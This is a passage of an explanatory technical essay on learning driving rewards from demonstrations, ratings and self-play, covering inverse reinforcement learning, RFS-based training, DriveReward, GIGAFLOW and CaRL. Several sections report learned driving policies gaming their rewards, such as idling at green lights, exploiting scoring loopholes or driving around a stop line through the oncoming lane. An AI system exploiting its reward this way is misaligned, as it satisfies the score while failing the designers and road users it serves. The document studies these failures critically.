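*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which a set of demonstrations earns a high return. That reward is then used to train a policy, and it can also score situations the demonstrator never reached.

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. If the car receives 5 points at every step, whatever it does, all drives of the same length get the same total reward, so the demonstrations are optimal, but so is any other way of driving.

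*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which one car follows another on a highway. In slightly simplified form, each action leaves either a long gap, coded 1, or a short one, coded 0. The driver leaves a long gap 90% of the time and a short one the other 10%. The reward is $\alpha$ times the gap, and $\alpha$ is unknown. The driver is right 90% of the time if $\alpha$ is positive, but only 10% of the time if it is negative. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal the sign of $\alpha$.

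Copying the driver earns $0.9\alpha$, the same as the driver earns, whatever $\alpha$ is. If the designer correctly assumes that $\alpha$ is positive, inverse reinforcement learning can do better by always leaving a long gap, which earns $\alpha$. The improvement comes entirely from that assumption. If $\alpha$ is actually −1, the same policy earns −1, which is worse than the driver's −0.9.

This ambiguity also matters in less artificial cases. Suppose every school street in the recordings has speed humps, and drivers slow down on all of them. A reward that penalises jolts fits these drives as well as one that penalises speed near children, but a car trained to avoid jolts wouldn't slow down on a school street without humps. Testing on more streets with humps would not reveal the problem, so the test has to include places where the candidate rewards lead to different driving.

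The *maximum-entropy* method, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose drives with higher returns. If a drive's actions have predictable results, its probability is

$$
P(\tau) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp R_\theta(\tau')},
$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the return of drive $\tau$ and the sum covers every possible drive. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of measurements, such as speed and clearance, training ends when the model's average for each measurement matches the drivers'. Of all the distributions with those averages, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond them.

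Suppose only two drives are possible behind the cyclist, following with a return of 1 and passing with a return of 0. The formula predicts that $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, of drivers will follow. A constant reward would predict 50%, so it no longer fits drivers who mostly follow. But adding 10 to both returns still doesn't change the prediction, because the extra factor cancels. There are also several possible explanations for 73% of drivers following. Most drivers may mildly prefer to follow, or all of them may strongly prefer to pass but see a van coming 73% of the time.

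### Matching the expert under every plausible reward

A designer can avoid choosing among the rewards that fit. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as a game:

$$
\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \big[ J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \big].
$$

Here $J(\pi_E, r)$ is the expert's average return under reward $r$, and $J(\pi, r)$ is the learner's. One part of the program searches a family of rewards, $\mathcal{R}$, for the one under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert. The learner then improves under that reward, and the two steps repeat. The family might include rewards for staying near the lane centre and for obeying the speed limit. A constant reward is harmless here because it gives the learner and the expert the same return.

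If the learner scores at most 2 points below the expert under every reward in a family of candidates, it is also at most 2 points worse under the true reward, even though nobody knows which reward that is. This holds only if the true reward is in the family. If none of the candidates measures distance to cyclists, the learner can match the expert under all of them and still pass cyclists too closely.

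Even a suitable family can give a false result if the recordings leave out the reason for the driver's actions. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drone films the highway from above but doesn't record tail lights. The car ahead slows down half the time. The driver holds back when its tail light comes on and accelerates otherwise, so the gap is always right.

In the recordings, a good gap always follows, whether the driver accelerates or holds back. A learner that can't see the light would conclude that any policy matches the driver. If it always accelerates, it gets the gap right only half the time, no better than copying the driver's actions at random. Only driving would reveal this fault, because the loss calculated from the recordings is zero. Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which imitation still works when the learner can't see everything, but applying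 them requires someone to draw a correct diagram of what causes what in the scene.

### When the learner can't do what the expert does

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study learners that can't copy the expert in every situation, however much data they have. For example, a human driver may understand a police officer's hand signals at a junction, while the car can't. Since such a learner can't avoid some mistakes, it needs to drive to find out which ones are serious.

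In the worst case, this can take an exponential number of attempts, even if the learner can ask the expert how good each action is. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add a condition. At the states the expert visits, they compare how much the best possible action would improve on the learner's current policy with how much the learner's available policies could improve on it. The largest difference, over all the learner's policies and all rewards in the family, is $\epsilon_\Pi$. The learner's limitations then add at most

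$$
H\,\epsilon_\Pi
$$

to its shortfall over a drive of $H$ steps. With 600 steps and $\epsilon_\Pi = 0.01$, that is 6 points, where each step is worth at most 1. More training can't remove this part of the shortfall. The bound avoids growth with the square of the drive's length only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays small, and in principle it can be as large as $H$.

The learner also needs suitable places to practise. Starting practice drives from states in the expert's recordings greatly reduces the exploration needed, because the learner doesn't have to find those states by itself. But not all of these states are equally useful. If an officer waves the human driver through a red light, the recording includes the middle of the junction, where a car that doesn't understand the officer's signal should never be. That car would learn more from practising in the queue at the light.

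Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting points from drives the learner could reproduce, even if those drives are worse than the expert's. They show that this helps when the added drives cover the states the learner's best available policy would visit. Their experiments use simulated robots, including a four-legged one in a maze, so they don't show how much the method would help a car.

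### Treating a written reward as a clue

A designer who has already written a reward has given some evidence about what they want, even if the formula is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this evidence in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that the designer chose the written reward $\tilde r$ because it produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. If the true reward is $r^*$, the probability of writing $\tilde r$ is

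$$
P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, J(\pi_{\tilde r}, r^*)\big),
$$

where $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that the written reward produces in those situations and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the written reward doesn't mention horses. The designer may not mind the car passing horses fast, or may want the car to lose 5 points for each fast pass. If the designer tested the reward in a simulator with one horse per drive, and the car passed it fast, the omission is strong evidence that the designer doesn't mind. With $\beta = 1$, and ignoring the normalising constants, it multiplies the odds of the first possibility against the second by $e^5$, or about 150. If the simulator had no horses, the omission is no evidence either way.

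A cautious planner can then take the worst plausible reward into account and slow down for the horse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on simulated maps, where a robot avoided lava that the designer had not considered. In traffic, the same caution could make a car stop for every unfamiliar object, including a plastic bag. The method also needs a way to represent the missing item, since a planner that has no measurement for horses can't be uncertain about how much weight the reward should give them.

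Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, deal with missing items by letting people mark stretches of driving they dislike. One of their test rewards, for a simulated highway, has no penalty for changing lanes. The method works in rounds:

1. The policy trains for a while on the current reward.
2. A person watches the drives with the highest returns, marks any bad stretches and says which feature made them bad, such as the car's sideways position.
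3. The program makes many variations of each marked stretch, keeping that feature and randomising the others.
4. A network learns to predict how often the person would mark a given stretch, and its prediction becomes a penalty in the next round.

Showing the drives with the highest returns makes sense because reward hacking is most likely to appear in them. According to Gajcin and colleagues, the method corrected the faulty reward in all three test environments. But a program supplied the feedback, marking any stretch with more than two lane changes in five steps. The researchers had left out the penalty themselves, so they knew what the correction should be. A real designer would have to recognise the fault from a few drives without already knowing the correction.

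### Asking people to compare drives

People can also compare two drives and say which they prefer. The usual way to turn such answers into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$
P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}} .
$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two possible drives. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. An occasional mistaken answer does less damage than in Shi and Knox's method of choosing weights.

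Suppose 80% of people prefer following the cyclist to passing at one metre. The model then scores following $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ points above the close pass. If 60% prefer passing at two metres to following, the wide pass scores another $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ points higher. The wide pass is therefore 1.79 points above the close one, and the model predicts that 86% of people will prefer it.

Nobody has answered that last question yet, so it can test the learned reward. If only 60% choose the wide pass, a single score for each drive doesn't describe these people's preferences well. If 86% do, the reward predicts their opinions, though they could all be wrong about the danger. The test also covers only the kinds of drive that people compared. Gajcin and colleagues point out that comparisons tend to cover too few situations and that each answer carries little information.

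People's comparisons of driving styles can contradict their own demonstrations. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare how people drive with how they want an autonomous car to drive. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, but they believed the style they preferred was their own. Their preferences varied with the situation.

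A car that copied these people perfectly would therefore drive more aggressively than they wanted. Asking them whether the car should drive as they do would not have revealed this, because many would have said yes. The study shows that a reward inferred from someone's driving can differ from one inferred from their opinions as a passenger, though it doesn't show that the more defensive style is safer.

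### Rating the paths a car could take

Waymo has built human ratings into a benchmark, the end-to-end driving dataset WOD-E2E, which Xu, Lin and colleagues described in 2025. The dataset consists of rare and difficult situations. For each rated scene, human raters score up to three possible paths from 0 to 10. The path that the recorded driver took is one of the candidates, so it doesn't automatically get the highest score.

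The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a planned path with the rated paths at three and five seconds into the plan. Each rated path has a box around its position at each of those times. A plan inside the box gets that path's rating, and the score falls the further outside the box the plan is. If the plan is near several rated paths, it gets the highest of the resulting scores.

Suppose the raters give 9 to following the cyclist and 8 to a wide pass. A planner that passes can still score 8 even if the recorded driver followed, so RFS handles distinct manoeuvres better than distance from the driver's path does. But RFS measures distance from the few paths the raters scored, so a good manoeuvre that isn't among them gets a low score. Like other open-loop scores, it also leaves out how traffic would react to the car.

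### Giving the raters something to choose between

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses RFS both to test planners and to train one. The researchers, mainly at Li Auto and Tsinghua University, call their method DIAL. They first measured how good a planner's best suggestions were by having it propose up to 128 paths for each scene and using the human ratings to pick the best. A car can't do this *oracle selection* on the road because nobody has rated the scene in front of it.

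The human driver's average score was 8.13. Four planners trained by imitation scored lower, even when judged by the best of 128 sampled paths. Most of their samples were small variations on the recorded manoeuvre.

To get more variety, Lu and colleagues labelled each recorded path with one of eight *intents*: cruising, changing lanes to the left or right, turning left or right, making a U-turn, accelerating or slowing down. They assigned the labels using simple rules based on the path's shape and speed. They then trained the planner to produce a path for a given intent, sometimes leaving out the label. The program can compare the planner's outputs with and without the label to push a plan further towards the requested manoeuvre.

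With intents, the best of about eight samples matched the human's score of 8.13, and the best of 128, with 16 for each intent, reached 9.14. The raters must therefore have preferred something other than the human's drive in many scenes, which fits Basu and colleagues' finding that people don't always want a car to drive as a person did. Lu and colleagues list an earlier planner, RAP, that also passed the human's score, reaching 8.5 with the best of 64 samples.

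The next step was to train the planner to choose well by itself. For each scene, it proposed two paths per intent, 16 in all. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, gives path $i$ the *advantage*

$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},
$$

where $R_i$ is the path's score and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 paths. Training makes paths with positive advantages more likely. Dividing by the spread means that if all 16 paths are nearly the same, differences of a hundredth of a point count as much as differences of several points would in a varied group. The paths therefore need to represent different manoeuvres for the ratings to be useful.

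Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated sequences and tested on another 100. With the planner now choosing one path by itself, the test score rose from 7.70 to 8.21. Versions that used only one intent per scene peaked between 7.73 and 7.99 and then declined. In one of them, the training score kept rising while the test score fell, which Lu and colleagues treat as a sign of reward hacking. It could also be ordinary overfitting to a small set of ratings, and stopping early would be the remedy in either case.

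The planner's score of 8.21 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 sequences to choose when to stop training and which settings to report. Over the full set of rated sequences, most of which the planner had trained on, the score rose by 1.26 points, compared with 0.52 on the held-out sequences. The planner's lead of 0.08 over the human's 8.13 is also too small to show that it chooses better than a person.

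### Two loopholes in the rating score

Lu and colleagues changed RFS for training because they expected a policy to exploit it. RFS checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so a path could swerve through the cyclist's position at four seconds without lowering its score. They added checks at one, two and four seconds.

RFS also counts only the rated path that gives the highest score. A policy could therefore learn to match whichever well-rated path is easiest to hit in the training scenes. The training version instead averages over all the rated paths, with weights that depend only on the ratings:

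$$
\tilde R_a = \sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\; y_p\, d_{p,a}.
$$

Here $y_p$ is the rating of path $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that path at moment $a$. The setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the weights favour high ratings. Suppose the ratings are 9, 6 and 4, and $\tau$ is 0.3. A plan that matches only the first path scores about 5.5, and one that matches only the second scores about 1.5. The standard scores would be 9 and 6, so the new version rewards matching the best-rated path more strongly. Changing the plan doesn't change the weights.

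| Training reward | Highest held-out RFS |
|---|---:|
| Standard RFS | 7.99 |
| Five checking times | 7.97 |
| Weighted average, $\tau = 1$ | 8.15 |
| Both changes, $\tau = 1$ | 8.13 |
| Both changes, $\tau = 0.3$ | 8.21 |

The weighted average accounts for most of the gain. The extra checking times slightly lowered the score, but the test used standard RFS, which doesn't measure the moments those checks were meant to protect. The results therefore don't establish whether plans became safer at four seconds. Finding out would require measuring those moments separately or letting the planner drive in a simulator.

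### Replacing the raters with a model

Human ratings are expensive, and a planner in training produces far more paths than people can rate. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters to rate them instead. The model receives an image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation command and a proposed path. It writes an explanation, then scores the path on collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort, following the command and obeying the law.

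Most of these scores used no human opinions. A rule-based simulator labeled the five measures in the PDM score. A rule judged whether the car followed the command by checking whether its path ended close enough, sideways, to where the human's did. Qwen3.5, a much larger AI model, labeled legality as 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues then used the model's scores to train planners. On NAVSIM, adding the model's command and legality scores to the rule-based PDM score improved the collision measure for all three planners they tested, by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 100. It also lowered their progress scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

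In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, the costs were different:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Learned PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based score plus learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 128.3 | 11.4 |

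The learned PDM score produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the rule-based one did, although the judge had never trained on data from this simulator. Efficiency rose slightly this time, but comfort fell by more than half with every reward, a drop that the driving score does not show. The PDM score includes comfort, but Chen and colleagues note that nearly every path in their data gets full marks for it, and a term that is almost always 1 does little to make a planner drive more smoothly.

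The judge was less useful for choosing among finished plans. When a planner proposed four paths per scene, always picking the best would have raised its PDM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but the judge's choices raised it only to 90.5. They raised progress from 84.4 to 87.1 but lowered the collision measure from 98.4 to 98.0.

The judge's PDM scores can be checked against the rule-based version. On 5,000 test samples, the judge was right about collisions 80.6% of the time. Its accuracy on legality was 97.6%, but the reference labels were produced in the same way as the training data, so the high figure mostly shows that the small model matches the large one. If Qwen3.5 misses a red light hidden by glare, a judge that also misses it is scored as correct. The rule for solid lines also makes no exception for passing a very slow cyclist. Having people label a sample of the same paths would show how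 often the two models make the same mistake.

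## How well does a car drive if it never copies a human?

A policy can also learn without demonstrations or ratings, from a hand-written reward and a very large amount of simulated driving. In the best-known attempt, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in GIGAFLOW, a simulator developed at Apple, without any human driving data.

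### Learning among copies

The GIGAFLOW simulator gives the policy the positions of nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of other road users, but not their destinations. It doesn't render images. It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each, on distorted versions of eight artificial maps. Road users start in random places and head for random destinations. One small network controls all of them, including cyclists and pedestrians, so they all improve together as it learns, as in AlphaZero's self-play.

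Most of this driving is uneventful, so training discards the steps whose outcome was close to what a second network had predicted, about 80% of the total. This made learning 2.3 times as fast. A full run takes under ten days and costs under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres.

The policy needed much of that distance. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. After a billion training steps, only cars already on the right got past. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, every car got past reliably.

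### Choosing the weights after training

The reward has nine terms. Cars earn points for reaching waypoints and destinations, staying centred in their lane and aligned with it, and moving forward. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements, reversing, and crossing a stop line at a red light. They also lose a little for each step they spend moving.

GIGAFLOW adds these terms together, but gives each road user its own random weights, $c$. The policy receives its own weights as an input, so training solves

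$$
\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)} \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_j c_j\, r_j(s_t, a_t) \Big].
$$

A driver whose reward puts little weight on red lights learns to run them. Other drivers can't see that weight, so they have to learn to cope with drivers who might run a red light. After training, the designer can choose any weights in the range and get the matching driving style without retraining. This makes it much easier to try different weights, but someone still has to decide how heavily to weight a collision.

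Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested whether the weights have the intended effect in their own similar policy. Pairs in which both vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. The weight on leaving the road mattered less, and raising it beyond about 0.25 made no further difference.

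Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also limited red lights in training to ten seconds, because discounting gives later rewards less weight and could make running a long red light worthwhile. They made up to 5% of simulated drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason, so that the policy wouldn't learn to rely on everyone else driving well.

### How GIGAFLOW scored

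Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without further training. On three sets of CARLA routes, it had driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 out of 100. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and 187 in 44,097 scenes from Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five, all in Waymax. In many of the others, the scene began with two road users already overlapping, or simulated traffic swerved into the car. The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the collisions.

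They also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a long simulation. This figure isn't comparable to the rate for American drivers, about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every simulated driver's weights to prioritize safety. The policy therefore shared the road only with copies of itself that were also set to drive safely.

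### One reward term instead of many

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue that adding up many terms makes a reward harder to optimise. Their own reward for each step is

$$
r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T,
$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each $p_{t,i}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it is lower. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and deducts $T = 1$.

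They compared this with the reward from Roach, an earlier CARLA policy, which adds terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. With the Roach reward, some cars learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns points throughout the red phase, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time.

Each training update uses a group of simulated steps called a *mini-batch*. Increasing its size from 256 steps to 1,024 lowered the driving score from 34 to 2 with the Roach reward, but raised it from 21 to 38 with the simple reward. With larger batches, the Roach policy had learned to stay still on many routes, which still earned points for position and orientation, whereas a stationary car earns nothing under the simple reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that noise from small batches can help a policy get out of the habit of staying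 still, while large batches average that noise away.

Large batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. Training for 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with even larger batches, raised the driving score from 31 to 64. On nuPlan, the method scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. These were the best results for a learned planner at the time, but slightly below those of the rule-based PDM-Closed.

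This doesn't show that sums always scale badly. GIGAFLOW adds up nine reward terms and trains with batches of 256,000 steps. It also trains on far more experience and varies the terms' weights, either of which might help it avoid such dead ends.

The simple reward also fails Knox and colleagues' test of three drives, because a crash halfway earns 49 points while staying parked earns 0. A completed route earns 100. Jaeger and colleagues keep the deduction for a crash small so that a beginner isn't punished for starting to drive. The deterrent is mostly the loss of points for the rest of the route, so it weakens as the car progresses. Without discounting, a crash after 10% of the route loses 91 points, but a crash after 99% loses only 2. The reward does have an advantage in the cyclist scene. If there is enough time to finish the route either way, following and passing both earn 100, so the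 car has no reason to risk an overtake to save a few seconds, though discounting would restore some of that incentive.

### Passing the skill to a car with cameras

Both policies receive exact positions, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Newer systems such as OPTED therefore use this kind of policy as the teacher for a camera-based student policy.

DriveZero's teacher starts from random parameters and trains in up to 196,608 simulated worlds across 96 processors. The Xiaomi team that built DriveZero gives the teacher's reward as

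$$
r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big).
$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for serious events, which end the drive and set $d_t$ to 1, and $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ run from 0 to 1 and cover safety, compliance with rules, and comfort.

The teacher averages 93.01 across nuPlan's three test sets without searching while it drives. It reaches the 93.57 mentioned earlier by sampling several possible actions, simulating each for a few steps, and replacing its first choice only if another scores clearly better.

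The student receives only camera images and learns from paths that the teacher drives. Since the teacher accepts any goal, the team can send it to several goals from the same starting point to show the student manoeuvres that the recorded driver didn't make. The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with extra simulated training data.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a GIGAFLOW-style teacher with random reward weights. Their student then drove every vehicle in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws road users as plain boxes, while the teacher supplied the correct paths. Afterwards, they retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, so that it could handle real ones. They used the network from Kirby and colleagues, which allows a comparison with the same network trained on human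 paths. These are the scores in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human paths | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Human paths and extra simulated data | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play had the best average, but nearly all of its advantage over human paths came from the medium scenes, and it did much worse in the extreme ones. Self-play led more clearly, 33.2 to 20.7, with a simpler planner that outputs a single path. DriveZero, which also doesn't copy human paths, scored 46.6 on the same benchmark.

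### What a higher score than the human's shows

DriveZero's student beat the human drivers on NAVSIM by 0.5 points. The human drivers had lost points mainly on progress, and a 1.2-point gain in progress would be enough to produce the whole lead, with no improvement in safety. The student also chooses among its paths with a network that learned to predict the PDM score, so the student was trained to maximise what the benchmark measures.

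On nuPlan, DriveZero's teacher scored higher than the replayed human drive in both kinds of traffic. Replayed traffic is the fairer comparison because the other vehicles move as they did around the real driver, but even there the human's path scores only 94. The recorded drives presumably didn't end in crashes, so the human path must have lost at least some of its points because of how the benchmark defines good driving.

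That definition varies. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score ignores red lights altogether. They proposed the combined Waymax score themselves, and on it GIGAFLOW beat the human's recorded drive by 99.16 to at most 99.07. Sisask and colleagues list the measurements behind these scores, along with those for their own policy:

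| Driver in Waymax | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human's path | Distance driven, compared with the human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replay of the human's path | 0.61% | 0 m | 100% |
| GIGAFLOW | 0.43% | 5.87 m | 107% |
| Sisask and colleagues' Transformer | 2.20% | 8.34 m | 120% |

GIGAFLOW collided less often than the replayed human drive and ended up almost six metres away from it on average. Simulated traffic can run into a replayed car, which can't react, so the replay's collisions don't mean the human drove badly. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy written rules in short scenes without demonstrations, but they don't show whether a passenger or another driver would prefer its driving to the human's.

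### What still comes from people

Human driving still affects the training of DriveZero's teacher, even though the teacher never receives a human path to copy. Its simulations start from recorded nuPlan scenes, and pedestrians move as they did in the recordings. The teacher's goals come from the recorded driver's future positions, so it earns its bonus for going where the human went.

The recording also affects how much traffic the teacher meets. Some road users enter a scene late, and the simulator adds them only if the teacher is within 5 metres of the human's recorded position and within about 20 degrees of the human's recorded heading. This prevents a vehicle from appearing on top of the car, but a teacher that drives very differently from the human practises with fewer late arrivals.

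GIGAFLOW used no recordings in training, but in the Waymax test one of its goals was the place where the human's drive ended. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a simulator that generates its own traffic on real maps from Waymo and nuPlan. Its policies train without logged trajectories and can drive in cities and datasets they haven't trained on. They still receive exact positions, and connecting them to cameras is future work.

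A destination gives a car much less information than a demonstration does, because it doesn't show whether to pass a cyclist or how much room to leave. But cars trained without demonstrations still depend on human drives for sensible destinations, and on their designers' knowledge of what lanes and traffic lights are for.

### Conventions that only the copies share

Self-play works so well in Go partly because one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, if a strategy is the best possible reply to itself, no opponent can beat it on average over both sides. Drivers, however, also have to coordinate. When two cars meet where a side road joins a main road, they avoid a crash as long as both expect the same car to go first. A reward for arriving safely is the same whichever car that is, so self-play could settle on either convention. A car that learned that the side road goes first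 might pull out in front of a human who learned the opposite.

Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between two copies of their policy, one on a main road and the other behind a stop line that required it to yield. Their reward had no term for yielding at these lines. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When they hid the stop lines, the yielding changed in only one encounter.

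In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy through self-play, without human data. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of itself. Among replayed human drivers, it collided in 2.7% of cases and was at fault in 2.1% of cases. An imitation-based model trained on 52 days of human driving was at fault in 1.6%. When the researchers kept the self-play policy close to a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving, its at-fault rate fell to 0.7%.

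This supports the objection but doesn't test GIGAFLOW, which has a much more detailed reward and trains with a wide variety of drivers. Replayed drivers also can't slow down for a car that behaves unexpectedly, as real ones often would. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that reward terms and random variation can produce natural driving, but consider this approach laborious and brittle. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on GIGAFLOW.

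Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reply that their policy drove well "amidst human drivers". In both nuPlan and Waymax, however, versions of the IDM formula controlled the speed of the other vehicles. Human driving supplied only the scenes and, in Waymax, the paths that vehicles followed. More direct evidence comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how realistically a model reproduces recorded traffic. GIGAFLOW's policy scored 0.62 out of 1, higher than several models trained on human driving. But a model can resemble traffic in general and still misjudge who goes first at a junction. *SPACeR* (2025) treats this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving.

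*SHRED* (2026) points out a further problem with GIGAFLOW, which moves everyone, including pedestrians, with the same vehicle equations. A simulated pedestrian therefore can't step sideways off the kerb. SHRED gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different movements, rewards and ways of choosing goals.

### Courtesies without a reward

Sisask and colleagues, who want to use a self-play policy on the roads of Tartu, Estonia, trained one on a detailed map of the city. Their Transformer's driving scores on the three sets of CARLA routes were 29, 17 and 23, far below GIGAFLOW's. The Transformer had about a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500, so scale could explain part of the difference.

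Other failures came from the reward. In training, a car lost points for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. This caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest happened because CARLA defines a violation more strictly than their simulator did.

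The policy was also tested at crossings, where the reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the person in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. Driving behind someone avoids a collision and adds little time, so the reward doesn't favor stopping, though the pedestrian may well prefer it.

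Differences between simulators also made early versions of the policy steer too much or too little in CARLA, so they made hardly any progress. Randomly varying how strongly each training car responded to its controls fixed this, but a real car would also face sensor errors and hidden road users, which the training left out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation, so they make no claims about physical roads.

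Some of these faults have obvious fixes, such as a penalty for driving through the junction on red from any lane, or for passing a waiting pedestrian. Yielding at a stop line is harder. Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded, so they can't write a reward for it. They suggest learning it from human driving instead.

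## What happens when imitation and reward are combined?

Designers often use both imitation and reward because each helps where the other is weak. A policy can learn to yield at a stop line by copying people, whereas a reward for yielding is hard to write. A reward can easily penalise collisions, which are almost absent from recordings of careful drivers. There are several ways to combine the two objectives. In the table, $L(\pi)$ is the imitation loss of a policy $\pi$, $J_R(\pi)$ is its average return, and $\pi_0$ is a fixed policy already trained by imitation. The designer chooses $\lambda$, $c$, $\beta$ and $q$.

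| Method | Training objective |
|---|---|
| Add the two objectives | Maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda L(\pi)$ |
| Make outcomes a constraint | Minimise $L(\pi)$ subject to $J_R(\pi) \ge c$ |
| Imitate first, then use the reward | Start from the policy with the lowest $L(\pi)$, then maximise $J_R(\pi)$ |
| Penalise leaving the imitator | Maximise $J_R(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$ |
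| Choose among human-like drives | Pick at random from the share $q$ of $\pi_0$'s drives with the highest reward |

### Adding penalties to the imitation loss

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner for Waymo on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of human driving. The planner receives a view of the road from above and predicts the car's future positions. With imitation alone, it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them, so the researchers added a second group of losses:

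$$
\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{imit}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} + w_{\text{env}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} .
$$

The second group includes a collision loss, which measures how much the car's predicted position overlaps with other road users. A similar loss measures how much of the car is off the road. Both change smoothly with the predicted path, so ordinary supervised learning can train the planner on them without a simulator.

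These losses would soon have had little effect on real recordings, because the human drivers hadn't crashed and a planner that predicted their paths well would have no collisions to correct. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded paths. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original start and end. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the planner wouldn't learn to swerve.

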